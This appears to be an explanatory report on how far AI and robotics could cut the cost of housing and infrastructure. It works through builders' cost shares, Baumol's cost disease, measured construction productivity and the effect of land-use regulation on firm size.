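# How far AI could lower the cost of housing and infrastructure, given the limits of law, land, labour and materials

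## What goes into the price of a home or a railway, and which parts could AI touch?

Housing and infrastructure are the homes, roads, railways, power lines and waterworks that people have to build in place. In *Labor Productivity in Construction* (2025), Brian Potter, who studies building costs at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts housing costs at 31% of income for the median American renter and 21% for the median owner with a mortgage. He also finds that construction costs have almost always risen at least as fast as other prices, for as far back as the data go.

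Some forecasters expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to make most goods cheap and to speed up economic growth many times over. The strongest forecasts are of "explosive growth", usually defined as world output growing by at least about 30% a year. Housing and infrastructure are a hard case for these forecasts because their cost depends on land, legal permission, site labour and materials as well as on knowledge, which AI supplies most directly.

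### The claim that AI will make housing cheap

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made an early version of this argument in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. The title refers to the long, steady fall in the cost of computing power. Altman imagined the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. He argued that labour is the main cost at many stages of production, so if robots built a house from local materials using solar power, the house would cost roughly as much as renting the robots. This assumes that the owner already has the land.

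Altman has since grown more doubtful. In an October 2025 interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him how long AI would take to lower rents or home prices. Altman said housing "just looks super hard" and that AI had no "direct attack" on the problem any time soon, though odd second-order effects might still bring prices down. He was willing to bet on cheaper food and healthcare.

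Others remain confident. Elon Musk wrote in April 2026 that thanks to AI and robotics "everyone can have a penthouse if they want" (Barchart, *Elon Musk Says Everyone Can Have a Penthouse If They Want*). By November he was saying that a digital superintelligence could make castles as a "side project" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity*, 2026). Palmer Luckey, a founder of the defence company Anduril, has come closer to making an argument. He predicted a $1,000 pick-up truck within our lifetimes, with similar savings in homebuilding as steel, wood and energy get cheaper (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says AI will make hardware so cheap*). He thinks components are already cheap: "It's the transformation and the regulation that have made it really expensive." This is a claim about shares of cost, so it can be tested against a builder's accounts.

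### Where the money goes

The best-known breakdowns of home prices come from the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), the American industry's trade body, which surveys builders about every two years. In the latest published edition, *Cost of Constructing a Home in 2024* (2025), construction made up 64.4% of the average sale price, the highest share since the series began in 1998. NAHB does not divide that figure into labour and materials, so the table below applies Potter's rule of thumb, half labour and half materials, to NAHB's shares.

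| Part of the sale price | Share, 2024 | On a $500,000 home |
|---|---|---|
| Site labour | about 32% | $161,000 |
| Materials and components | about 32% | $161,000 |
| Finished lot | 13.7% | $68,500 |
| Builder's profit | 11.0% | $55,000 |
| Overhead and general expenses | 5.7% | $28,500 |
| Sales commission | 2.8% | $14,000 |
| Finance | 1.5% | $7,500 |
| Marketing | 0.8% | $4,000 |

A finished lot is a plot ready to build on, with its road, drains and utility connections, so its price includes some labour and concrete as well as land. NAHB's *60% of a Home's Sales Price Goes to Construction Costs* (2023) reports that the lot's share of a home's price fell from 18.5% in 2019 to 17.8% in 2022. These are national averages, so they don't show the share in places where land is most expensive.

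Construction costs are spread across many stages. Interior finishes account for 24.1% of them, the rough installation of plumbing, wiring and other main systems for 19.2%, framing for 16.6%, exterior finishes for 13.4% and foundations for 10.5%. Site work, final steps and miscellaneous costs make up the rest. Framing, which people tend to picture when they imagine a robot building a house, accounts for less than 11% of the sale price, including materials.

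The table has no separate line for design and engineering, or for regulation, which raises the cost of several stages. NAHB (2026) estimates regulatory costs separately. For an average new home priced at $499,500, it puts them at $46,795 during lot development and $84,939 during construction, or 26.4% of the price in total. The table already includes these costs. For example, a permit fee, or the stronger wall that a building code requires, is part of the cost of construction.

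The estimate deserves some caution because it rests largely on what developers and builders told an organisation with an interest in lighter regulation. It is also a gross cost, which doesn't subtract the benefits of the rules, such as houses that withstand earthquakes. Combined with the 2024 lot share, it would put regulation at about two thirds of the price of a finished lot, which looks high for a national average. The estimate isn't mainly a measure of waiting either, since much of the sum is fees and building code, as the property consultant Kaufman (2026) points out in an opinion piece, *Faster Permits and Robot Factories Help*.

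Like a home, a railway needs land, labour, concrete and steel. It also needs tunnelling machines, signals and years of engineering and management. But the cost of a mile of track varies so much between cities that comparing places is more revealing than comparing ingredients. New York paid about $2.5 billion a mile for the Second Avenue Subway. Potter compares this with $327 million a mile for similar tunnelling in Berlin, about 13% of the New York figure, and $243 million in Barcelona. Differences in stations and ground may explain some of the gap. Potter blames part of the high American cost on transit agencies that outsource much of their design and construction work, then manage contractors badly and overpay consultants. If New York could build as Berlin does, it would save far more than it could with most new technology, using machines that already exist.

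### Cost, price and rent

Construction cost, sale price and rent are easy to confuse. Construction cost is what a builder pays to put up the building. The sale price is what a buyer pays for the building and its land. Because a new home competes with existing ones, the builder cannot simply set this price at cost plus a margin. Rent is the price of living in a home for a month or a year.

Price and rent are connected through time. Baum-Snow and Duranton (2025), in *Housing Supply and Housing Affordability*, treat the price of a home as the discounted sum of the housing services it will provide in future. In the simplest case, with a constant yearly rent R after upkeep and a discount rate r, the price is

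P = R / r

A home that yields $25,000 a year is worth $500,000 at a discount rate of 5%. If the rate rises to 6.25%, the home is worth $400,000, a fifth less, even though the tenant's rent and the builder's costs haven't changed. A fall in home prices is therefore poor evidence on its own that it has become cheaper to build a home or to live in one.

American housing has become less affordable both to buy and to rent. Baum-Snow and Duranton find that even in small towns and rural counties, where land is most plentiful and the rules are loosest, home values rose by 6.9% a year between 2000 and 2022 and rents by 5.0%, while household incomes rose by 3.5%.

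The gap between construction cost and sale price is widest in a few large cities. Baum-Snow and Duranton call New York, San Francisco, Washington, Boston, Seattle and San Diego "superstar cities" because a home at the urban fringe there sells for at least $200,000 more than it costs to build. Land in a good location would be valuable even without regulatory restrictions, and that value accounts for part of the gap. Economists call the rest a regulatory wedge.

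These restrictions are land-use regulations, the rules on what an owner may build on a plot, such as zoning, height limits and minimum lot sizes. Permitting is the process of getting legal approval for a particular project, which covers the planning review and the technical check of the drawings. Either can change without the other. Kaufman observes that a city could process applications twice as fast and still allow only one house on each half-acre lot.

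Kaufman also describes a deal that shows how building costs could fall without lowering home prices. D.R. Horton, which built about 85,000 American homes in 2025, has signed up Promise Robotics to make components for more than 1,250 homes with AI-driven machines. Promise expects the homes to sell at current market rates, so any saving would first improve Horton's margin and schedule.

### The most that a free input can save

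A short calculation puts a limit on many of the claims about AI and housing. Suppose that a home needs fixed quantities of each input, so that no amount of extra design work can stand in for a missing brick. An input's cost share, s, is the part of the price that pays for it. If that input becomes cheaper by a fraction f, and the other prices stay where they are, the new price of the home is

P × (1 − f × s)

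Even if the input becomes free (f = 1), the price falls only by s, the input's share of the price. Replacing an input that makes up a twentieth of the price can therefore save at most a twentieth, however good the technology.

AI can already do much of the design work. If drawings, structural calculations and engineering make up 5% of the price of a new home, which is probably too high for a large builder that reuses its plans, free design would save $25,000 on a $500,000 home. Ordinary price movements are of a similar size. Builders told NAHB that the cost of materials for the same house had risen by a median of 6.7% in a year (*Cost of Materials Rises, Especially for Smaller Builders*, 2026). With materials at 32% of the price, that adds about $10,800, or more than two fifths of what free design would save. On the bolder assumption that AI also does all the office work and eliminates overhead,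 sales commission and marketing, the maximum saving rises by 9.3 percentage points, to about 14% of the price.

Site labour is a much larger target. By Potter's round figures, construction is 60% of the price and labour is half of that, or 30% of the price. The 2024 survey would make it 32%. If robots did all the site work at no cost and land prices didn't change, the $500,000 home would cost about $350,000. Robots will cost something, however, and at half the cost of human crews they would save 15% of the price.

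The saving could be larger for two reasons. If builders and agents take their profit and commission as a percentage of the price rather than as a fixed sum, both fall as the price falls, and free labour lowers the price by about 35%. A builder with unlimited free labour could also save on materials by using methods that now take too many hours. The size of this saving depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can replace another. But landowners may raise their prices when building gets cheaper, and buyers would then keep only part of the saving.

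The largest percentage that AI could take off the price of a home is smallest where housing is most expensive. Suppose two identical houses each include $160,000 of site labour, but one sells for $500,000 and the other, in a superstar city, sells for $1 million. Making that labour free would cut the price of the first house by 32% and the second by 16%.

These figures partly support Luckey's account of costs. Labour and regulation matter a great deal, but so do materials and components, which make up about as much of the price as labour does. If labour, materials and components were all free, a $500,000 home would still cost about $178,000 at today's land prices and margins.

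### Legal, physical and labour bottlenecks

Each input's share of the price shows the most that could be saved on it, but not how hard that saving would be to achieve. To judge the difficulty, it helps to sort the obstacles by what it would take to overcome them.

A legal bottleneck is one that a legislature, council or agency could remove by changing a rule. American codes commonly require two stairways in apartment buildings where European codes often accept one, and several American jurisdictions have now changed this. British law required the builders of a high-speed railway to build a very expensive shield to protect bats. Changing such rules can take years. Potter notes that the model building codes usually change only every three or five years, that tall timber buildings took more than a decade to get into them, and that some states still use versions from 2012 and 2015.

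Physical bottlenecks are limits of time, matter or space that no vote can change. Concrete has to harden. Plots ten minutes from the centre of Boston are in limited supply, and only the top floor of a building can hold a penthouse. A factory that makes large parts of houses can serve only the area within about a day's drive, because the parts are so heavy and bulky that hauling them further costs too much. Better design can reduce the time, materials and space a project needs, but it can't eliminate the need for them.

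Labour bottlenecks last until machines can do the work more cheaply than people. The relevant measure is labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour. Potter estimates that an American house takes about 86.5 hours of labour per 100 square feet, or roughly 1,700 hours for a 2,000-square-foot house. A crew that could build the same house in 850 hours would have doubled its productivity. Progress in AI and robotics affects this kind of bottleneck more directly than the other two.

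An obstacle to lower costs often has several causes. American lifts cost far more than European ones partly because regulations require larger cars and partly because a powerful installers' union resists prefabrication, so a robot that could install lifts would not by itself bring the price down to the European level. A housing factory would replace site labour, but it can only serve the area its lorries can reach economically, and within that area it has to meet many different sets of rules, since the United States has roughly 20,000 permitting jurisdictions.

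## What is Baumol's cost disease, and does it explain why building is expensive?

Baumol's cost disease occurs when an industry's productivity grows slowly but its wages keep up with those in faster-growing industries, which raises its prices relative to theirs. Builders' wages make up about half the cost of building a house, and they depend partly on what workers could earn in other industries. If cost disease is why building is expensive, AI could make the problem worse by raising productivity faster in other industries than in construction.

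### Two sectors and one wage

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, the economist William Baumol (1967) imagined an economy with two sectors, where output per hour stays constant in one and grows at a steady rate in the other. Workers can move between the two, so both must pay about the same wage. For simplicity, Baumol ignored all costs except labour and assumed that wages in both sectors rise as fast as productivity in the growing one.

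In the growing sector, each hour of work costs more but yields more in the same proportion, so the cost of each unit stays the same. In the stagnant sector, each hour costs more and yields no more, so costs rise by the full amount of the wage increase. If productivity in the growing sector rises by a fraction g each year, the relative price of the stagnant sector's output after t years has multiplied by

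(1 + g)^t

Suppose that everyone earns $30 an hour, that a house takes 1,700 hours to build, as Potter estimates, and that a factory takes 100 hours to make a machine. Counting only labour, the house costs $51,000 and the machine $3,000, so the house costs as much as 17 machines. If factory productivity then grows by 10% a year for 20 years while building productivity stays flat, a machine will take about 15 hours to make, and wages, rising in step with factory productivity, will reach about $202 an hour. The machine will still cost $3,000, but the house will cost about $343,000, as much as 114 machines. The price of the house relative to the machine will be 6.7 times what it was. With factory productivity growth of 2% a year, it would rise by only about half.

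Real houses contain factory-made parts, which reduce the effect. If materials are half of the construction cost and their makers' productivity keeps pace with the rest of industry, the relative price rises by a factor of 3.9 instead of 6.7.

The house in this example is no harder to afford than before, because it still costs 1,700 hours' wages. Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, make the same point about a Beethoven string quartet, which takes four players 40 minutes today, just as it did in 1826. American production workers' real wages rose about 23-fold between 1826 and 2010, and so did the cost of the players' time. The performance became "costlier but not less affordable", because society had grown richer by producing other things more efficiently.

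A society with cost disease can still have more of everything. Suppose that builders grow from 5% of the workforce to 26% over the 20 years. The country can then build 5.2 times as many houses a year and make 5.2 times as many other goods, even though no builder works any faster. It would still need land for the houses and permission to build them.

People may not choose to spend their new wealth this way. Baumol expected some stagnant sectors to shrink almost to nothing as rising prices drove customers away. Others, such as education, would keep their customers and employ a growing share of the workforce, which would slow the growth of the whole economy.

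### Tests across industries

William Nordhaus (2008) tested these ideas in *Baumol's Diseases*, using American industry data for 1948 to 2001. He measured productivity both as output per hour and as total factor productivity (TFP), which compares output with all inputs together. Among 28 industries with fairly reliable output data, each percentage point of slower annual productivity growth was associated with relative prices growing about 0.97 points faster. Over the half-century, differences in productivity growth explained around 85% of the variation in relative price changes. Real output also tended to grow about three quarters of a point more slowly for each point of slower productivity growth.

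Wages grew at different rates across industries, but the differences hardly depended on each industry's own productivity growth. Nordhaus estimated that the productivity gap between the best and worst performers could account for a difference in wage growth of about 8% over the whole period, while the actual range was 132%.

Nordhaus counts construction among the stagnant industries. However, a price index that misses improvements in quality overstates price rises and understates productivity growth, so bad data alone could produce the pattern that Baumol predicted. Nordhaus's results for the 28 well-measured industries are the best evidence that the pattern is real.

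Helland and Tabarrok found it again in 139 industries between 1987 and 2016. They found little sign that growing regulation had raised prices. But their index of regulation comes from the text of federal rules, and zoning is mostly local, so this is weak evidence about housing.

They also suggest a way to recognise the Baumol effect. People should buy less of something that simply becomes more expensive to produce, but if its price rises because other industries have become more productive, people are also richer and may buy more of it. Americans have more teachers per pupil than in 1970 and more doctors per head than in 1960, although both cost more. In *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, the economist Arnold Kling offers the rival explanation that governments subsidise demand and restrict supply in health care and education. Since a subsidy can also raise both prices and purchases,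 a rise in both does not prove that the Baumol effect is the cause.

### Three causes of a rising price

Construction can become more expensive because its productivity grows slowly, because rules limit how much people may build, or because each building has to meet higher standards. These causes can act together, but they affect wages, land prices and the amount built differently.

| Cause | Builders' wages | Land prices | Amount built |
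|---|---|---|---|
| Slow productivity | Rise with wages in other industries | No direct rise; costlier building leaves less money for land | Grows more slowly than other output, but can still increase |
| Limits on quantity | No general rise, though high rents can push up local pay | Rise steeply for plots with permission to build | Stays low even when prices far exceed building costs |
| Higher standards | Little change | Flat or falling, unless buyers value the improvement | Fewer homes, with more labour and materials in each |

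Land prices are the most useful clue to whether building costs or limits on the number of homes are making housing expensive. Higher building costs push land prices down, because competition from existing homes limits what builders can charge, leaving them less to spend on land. When the number of homes is limited, land prices rise because buyers bid against each other for the few available, and the owners of plots with permission to build collect the difference between the sale price and the building cost.

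Slow productivity growth is the only cause of rising building costs that counts as Baumol's disease, because only its effect depends on progress in other industries. If productivity stopped growing everywhere, the disease would stop too, but a city could still raise costs by banning flats or requiring sprinklers. Scarcity is easy to mistake for Baumol's disease in a growing economy, because growth raises builders' wages and also gives buyers more money to bid for a limited number of homes.

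The cost of higher standards is hard to separate from other regulatory costs. According to NAHB's *Just One More Week* (2026), the cost of regulation during construction rose from 13.3% of a new home's price in 2021 to 17.0% in 2026, largely because of higher permit fees and changes to building codes. A code change may make a house safer or warmer, but a higher fee raises the price without improving the building.

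### How much of the cost of building this explains

Baumol's cost disease probably explains part of the long rise in construction costs. *Building Costs and House Prices* (Potter and Syverson, 2025) finds that the cost of building an American house has more than doubled since 1950, after inflation. Helland and Tabarrok, using a different index, put the real increase at only about 40%.

*Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Choi and Lee, 2026) divides the rise in relative construction prices since the mid-1990s into contributions from wages, capital, materials and productivity. Falling total factor productivity accounts for 47% of the American increase and an average of 59% across 13 rich countries. Wages and materials also pushed American prices up. This is worse than Baumol's disease, because construction productivity has fallen by these figures,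 while productivity in the stagnant sector of Baumol's model stays flat.

Baumol's explanation for stagnant sectors doesn't fit building well either. He thought productivity was hard to raise where labour is itself the product, as in teaching or live music, but home buyers pay for the finished house, however little labour went into it. Baumol did say that the building of "large and stately houses" had almost disappeared, but he blamed the cost of running them more than the cost of construction. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) points out that homes built per construction worker rose rapidly between 1940 and 1970, so stagnation is not inherent to building.

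Baumol's disease explains much less about what buyers pay. Since 1975, American house prices have risen over 60% more than building costs, by one of the indexes that Potter and Syverson use. In each period they tested after 2000, growth in building costs explained less than 4% of the differences between cities in house price growth. Cities with high building costs don't always have high prices, either. Of 74 cities, Chicago had the fourth-highest building costs in 2024 but ranked 39th for the price of new homes per square foot, while Miami ranked 46th for costs and seventh for prices. The disease raises prices by raising building costs, so it cannot account for Miami's high prices. Scarcity is a more likely explanation. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Protecting and Rebuilding the American Dream of Homeownership* (2026) attributes the rapid rise in American house prices between 2012 and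 2021 to scarcity, as strong demand met a supply restricted by bureaucratic costs and delays.

Cost disease also can't explain why a mile of subway costs so much more in New York than in Berlin, since German builders compete with other industries for workers too. Helland and Tabarrok agree that it is unlikely to explain infrastructure costs in large American cities. They blame union contracts that require inefficient methods and a legal system that lets many parties block a project. They add that these cities make do with century-old subways and sewers because taxpayers won't pay for new ones, as one would expect when costs rise faster than wealth.

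### Why substitution makes the saving larger

If slow productivity growth is part of why building is expensive, AI could help by making site labour cheaper. If a builder keeps using the same amount of every input, even free labour cuts the price only by labour's share of it, but a builder who can change methods will save more.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this flexibility. If σ is 0.5 and labour becomes 10% cheaper relative to the other inputs, the builder uses about 5% more labour for each unit of the others. If σ is 0, the proportions never change. For a constant σ other than 1, the cost of a home as a fraction of its old cost is

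c = [s × p^(1 − σ) + (1 − s)]^(1/(1 − σ))

Here s is labour's original share of the cost and p is its new price as a fraction of the old one. Other prices stay the same. When σ is below 1 and labour becomes free, p is zero and the formula shrinks to

c = (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ))

With s = 0.3, the cost falls to 0.70 of its old level if σ is 0, and to 0.70², or 0.49, if σ is 0.5. On a $500,000 home, the higher σ saves a further $105,000. The table shows how the result depends on the price of labour and σ. The values of σ are illustrations, not estimates for the building industry.

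| Price of labour | Cost if σ = 0 | Cost if σ = 0.5 | Cost if σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the old price | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| A tenth of the old price | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Free | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Substitution increases the saving because free labour can replace things that still cost money. Robots that cost nothing to run could spend days cleaning old bricks for reuse, or shaping a floor so that it needs less concrete. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, the builder uses 30% less of everything else, which cuts the remaining cost from 70% of the original total to 49%. The extra saving is small when the cost of labour has halved, and becomes large only when labour is nearly free.

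Rules can also keep σ low. If labour were free, builders could save land by building upwards, but not where zoning limits height. Similarly, a code that prescribes a particular material prevents builders from using less of it.

### How AI could deepen the disease or reverse it

The economist Salim Furth (2023), in *Hopefully, AI will create a perpetual housing crisis*, expects AI to make Baumol's cost disease worse. He thinks software will improve most work long before machines can do jobs like plumbing, where the physical problems differ from one building site to the next. Most people would then be richer and would spend much of the extra money on housing. Furth cites one estimate that housing spending rises in proportion to income, and another that it rises two thirds as fast. Some of this money would pay for more or better homes where builders can respond to the demand, but where they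 can't, it would mostly raise prices, adding the effect of scarcity to that of Baumol's disease.

Wages could complicate this forecast. In Baumol's model, construction firms have to raise wages because their workers could otherwise leave for better-paid jobs. If AI takes over office work and leaves fewer such jobs, more people may look for construction work, as Furth also expects, and builders' wages may rise less. Homes would then cost less to build, but people who lost well-paid jobs might still be unable to afford them.

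AI would reverse the disease if it raised productivity faster in building than in the rest of the economy. If productivity grew by 12% a year in building and 10% elsewhere, building's relative price would fall by about 30% over 20 years. But Furth argues that any invention powerful enough to transform construction would have even larger effects in most other fields. If productivity instead grew by 5% a year in building and 10% elsewhere, building's relative price would rise to about 2.5 times its starting level over the same period, even though the 1,700-hour house would take only about 640 hours. A buyer whose wages had kept up with the rest of the economy would need to work 62% fewer hours to pay for the labour in that house.

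## Why has construction productivity stagnated for fifty years?

Productivity growth of even 5% a year would be a sharp break with construction's record over the past fifty years. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) finds that value added per American construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, after adjusting for changes in construction prices. Value added is the value of an industry's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys from other industries. Manufacturing productivity, by contrast, rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

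### The record in America and elsewhere

Construction productivity in America grew faster than the wider economy's during the 1950s and well into the 1960s, and began to decline only in the late 1960s. Goldman Sachs estimates that output per construction worker has fallen an average of 0.6% a year since 1965, while productivity in the wider economy has grown about 1.6% a year. Lesprom's *US construction labor productivity falls 30% from 1970 to 2024* reports the total decline over that period, based on the bank's figures.

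Other rich countries have a similar problem. Goolsbee and Syverson found that construction productivity fell in 16 of 29 countries between 1996 and 2019. Across all 29, it grew by an average of 0.4% a year, against 1.6% for their economies overall. Goldman Sachs also found weak construction productivity across advanced economies, with the worst decline in the United States.

American data don't support the idea that too little investment caused the stagnation. Between 1950 and 2020, the construction industry's capital stock grew 7.8-fold in current dollars, compared with 6.5-fold for the economy as a whole. Capital per worker also grew slightly faster in construction, and investment didn't slow when productivity began to fall.

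### How much of the decline is a measurement error?

Statisticians can't simply count what the industry produces, because a hospital and a garage aren't units of the same thing. Instead they start from the money value of construction and remove the effect of rising prices:

productivity = (money value of output / price index) / labour

Any error in the price index therefore becomes an error in measured productivity. Suppose the money value of builders' output doubles over 20 years with the same workforce, and the price index doubles too. Measured productivity hasn't changed. But if homes have improved, and the price of a home of constant quality has risen by only 50%, then builders are producing a third more than before.

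Until 1969 the construction price index and the index for the whole economy both rose by about 2.4% a year. From 1970 construction prices rose by 5.47% a year and prices in general by 3.37%. Over 50 years, that difference makes construction about 2.7 times as expensive relative to prices in general. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general index to adjust construction output for inflation, the industry's productivity almost kept up with the rest of the economy. This shows how heavily the measured decline depends on the construction price index, but it doesn't correct the measurement, because it assumes that building has not become more expensive relative to other things.

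They then checked whether rising costs could explain the rising prices. The materials and services that builders buy had gone up in price about as fast as everything else. Construction pay had grown only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than average pay, and profit margins had hardly widened. The two main remaining explanations are that builders now use more labour and materials for the same output, or that the index misses improvements in quality. Input prices can't distinguish between these, because a better-insulated house may contain more material and labour at ordinary prices.

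In *Can Measurement Error Explain Slow Productivity Growth in Construction?*, Garcia and Molloy, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimate in three ways how much quality improvement the published figures miss. One way was to build a new price index from detailed cost data, holding many more features of a building constant. In their largest estimate, unmeasured quality took 0.5 points a year off measured productivity growth between 1987 and 2019. Other faults in the price indexes took off another 0.2 points, mostly because statisticians partly rely on house prices to adjust the figures for some commercial buildings. Correcting for both turns a published decline of 0.5% a year into growth of about 0.2%. Goldman Sachs makes a correction of the same size for 1990 to 2024, which reduces the annual decline from 1.0% to 0.3%.

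Errors in counting workers, by contrast, probably make productivity look higher than it is. Garcia and Molloy suspect that official figures miss many undocumented workers, which would mean builders use more labour than the statistics record.

Productivity can also be measured by counting homes, which needs no price index. Goolsbee and Syverson find that builders of single-family houses completed 2.63 homes per employee a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. But the homes got bigger, so floor area per employee rose by about 0.5% a year. Potter compares hours of work instead. Government surveys found that 100 square feet of house took 85 hours in 1962 and 82 hours in 1969, slightly less than the 86.5 hours in modern estimating guides. Today's house has more bathrooms, better insulation and stronger connections against wind and earthquakes, so builders do produce somewhat more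 in the same hours.

| Measure | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Construction productivity, as published (Garcia and Molloy) | 1987–2019 | −0.5% |
| The same, with the largest corrections | 1987–2019 | +0.2% |
| Single-family homes per employee (Goolsbee and Syverson) | 1990–2020 | about −1% |
| Single-family floor area per employee | 1990–2020 | +0.5% |
| Productivity of all non-farm business (Garcia and Molloy) | 1987–2019 | +2.0% |

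Construction productivity has therefore probably been close to flat since the late 1980s. The fall in the 1970s is harder to judge. In a 1985 study cited by Potter, the economist Steven Allen attributed most of the measured decline between 1968 and 1978 to workers moving from roads and other civil engineering, which use a lot of machinery, to houses, which use a lot of labour. The 40% drop may well be overstated, but no correction so far brings construction close to the rest of the economy.

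### The postwar boom

D'Amico and colleagues trace the number of new homes per construction worker back to 1900. The number stayed flat until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then fell sharply. For much of the boom, it grew faster than the number of cars produced per car worker. In 2022, American general contractors started 0.98 homes per employee, almost the same as the 0.96 in 1939. Over roughly the same period, annual output per car worker rose from about 5 cars to 25.

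These figures are rough. For some years the economists had to estimate how many people general contractors employed. The series also swings with the business cycle, so the boom looks larger because it starts in the Depression. Homes have grown since 1970, and more workers now do renovations. D'Amico and colleagues calculate that, after allowing for both, productivity has been constant at best since 1970. Growth may also have been slower late in the boom, since government surveys of working hours imply that labour per square foot fell by only about 0.5% a year between 1962 and 1969.

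Even so, postwar builders organized housebuilding in a new way. In 1947 Levitt & Sons bought 1,400 acres of farmland on Long Island, and by the following year it was finishing more than 35 houses a day. It adapted the assembly line by moving crews from house to house. The firm split the work into 26 steps, gave each to a specialist team, timed the teams' movements and assembled as much as it could off site. It built just over 17,000 houses there and sold them for an average of $7,990, or about $101,000 in 2023 dollars. Other large builders across the country copied these methods. Americans started 15.1 million homes in the 1950s, twice as many as in the 1940s, and real building costs didn't rise.

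### How small projects could hold back technology

D'Amico and colleagues think that land-use regulation ended the boom by making large projects too hard to get approved. In their model, a project of b homes wins approval with probability

a(b) = (b₀ / b)^ρ

where b₀ is the largest project sure to be approved and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how strict the regulator is. If ρ is 0, every project gets through. Suppose that b₀ is 10 homes and ρ is 0.5. A 40-home project then has a 50% chance, so on average it yields 20 homes, while four separate 10-home projects yield all 40. A 1,000-home project has only a 10% chance. Developers respond by proposing smaller projects.

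They could make up for this by running more projects at once, but a developer can't be everywhere. The model gives the productivity of a developer's s-th project as

z = A × K^(1/κ) × s^(−1/ω)

Here A is the developer's skill, K is spending on technology, κ sets how quickly the returns to that spending diminish, and ω measures how well the developer can supervise many sites. If ω is 4, the tenth project is 56% as productive as the first. Developers stop adding projects when the next one is not worth taking on. Because each project is now small, the firm is small too.

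Small firms have less reason to invest in technology. A new system that costs $1 million and saves $1,000 on each house pays for itself after 1,000 houses, more than most builders will ever build. In the model, every developer spends the same fraction of revenue on technology, so a firm with half the revenue invests half as much, which lowers its productivity.

This chain depends on regulators judging each project. A large one-off entry cost, such as an expensive licence, would usually lead instead to fewer, larger firms that invest more. Federal rules on manufacturing mostly apply after a factory is running, and large firms often find them easier to comply with than small firms do. D'Amico and colleagues suggest that this is how regulation could expand across the economy and hold back builders but not manufacturers.

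### How well the evidence fits

American builders are small. About 40% of the people who build new single-family houses work in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% of manufacturing workers. Among general building contractors, the share of employees in workplaces with more than 20 people grew until 1972, then fell to 53% by 2016. In manufacturing, the share stayed around 91%.

Projects have shrunk too, though less dramatically. D'Amico and colleagues counted houses built close together within the same two years as one project. The largest 1% of projects supplied 37% of new houses in 1950–51 and 24% in 2018–19. Developments of several thousand homes have disappeared, but the median project was a single house throughout, and the cutoff for the top 1% has been a little under 150 houses, on average, since 1950.

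Larger construction firms tend to be more productive. Across construction as a whole, a firm with 10% more employees earns only about 1% more revenue per worker after subtracting payments to subcontractors, so a firm 50 times as large as another would earn about 50% more per worker. The gap is much larger when measured in homes built: firms with 500 or more employees build about four times as many per worker as firms with fewer than 20. That comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of size, because it counts only a firm's own employees and some firms leave much of the work to subcontractors.

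Even a real link can run both ways, since well-run firms win more business and grow. D'Amico and colleagues have no experiment that would separate the two effects, so they assume different answers. They imagine moving workers between size classes until construction matches manufacturing, and calculate the change in productivity as

Δ = φ × Σ (N′ⱼ − Nⱼ) × aⱼ

Nⱼ is the share of construction workers now in firm size class j, N′ⱼ is the share of manufacturing workers in that class, and aⱼ is output per worker in that class as a multiple of the current average. φ is the fraction of the observed link between firm size and productivity that comes from size making firms more productive.

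| Assumed causal share (φ) | Gain in homes per worker | Gain in revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 119% | 90% |
| Half | 59.5% | 45% |
| A tenth | 11.9% | 9% |

The study's headline figure of about 60%, which D'Amico and colleagues keep in their April 2026 version, comes from the middle row. A 60% rise would be large for any industry, but if construction productivity really has fallen by 40% since 1970, the rise would only return it to about its 1970 level. Builders were probably never as large as manufacturers, even in Levitt's day, so reversing the decline in their size since 1970 would raise productivity by less than 60%.

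To see how firm size relates to regulation, the economists compared metropolitan areas using an index of regulatory strictness based on a survey of local rules. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between Atlanta and San Francisco, is associated with 12% lower receipts per building establishment, a third less employment in large firms and about 20% fewer new homes per resident. Across all construction, however, revenue per worker is only about 5% lower in the stricter places, which is far too small a difference to explain fifty years of divergence. Regulation might still do more harm than these comparisons can detect if strict rules in many large cities shrink the national market for new building methods and so slow progress everywhere.

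Garcia and Molloy (2023) provide better evidence in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction* because they follow places over time. They find that homebuilding productivity fell most between 1980 and 2019 where housing supply was tightest, especially where permits took a long time. It also fell more in areas with more building in the urban core, where crowded sites could slow work regardless of the rules.

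The evidence that land-use controls held back innovation in construction is mixed. Patents per construction worker fell after 1970, while patents per manufacturing worker soared. Over the past fifty years, listed construction companies have spent 0.04% of their revenue on research and development, compared with 3.58% in manufacturing. But construction's share of all American patents peaked at 8.5% in 1909 and has fallen ever since, to 2.5% in 2020. Much of that decline came before land-use controls grew, and it continued through the boom.

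The rise in regulation also roughly coincides with the decline in construction productivity. D'Amico and colleagues track regulation by counting court cases about land use, which began to rise after 1973. In Goolsbee and Syverson's data, productivity began to fall a few years earlier.

### Rival explanations

Potter thinks the main obstacles come from the nature of building work. Factories become efficient by repeating the same operation, but building sites differ in shape, slope, soil, climate and local rules. Americans buy about 15 million cars and 100 billion aluminium cans a year but only about a million new single-family houses, and most other types of building are far rarer. Factory-built parts also need extra structure to withstand transport and extra joints to fit together on site, which cancels much of the saving from making them in a factory.

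The way builders organise work also makes change risky. Many subcontractors share a project, often with little contact between them, and rely on custom and experience to fill in what the drawings leave out. A builder who tries a new method has to pay for fuller drawings and training, and one misunderstanding can wipe out the saving.

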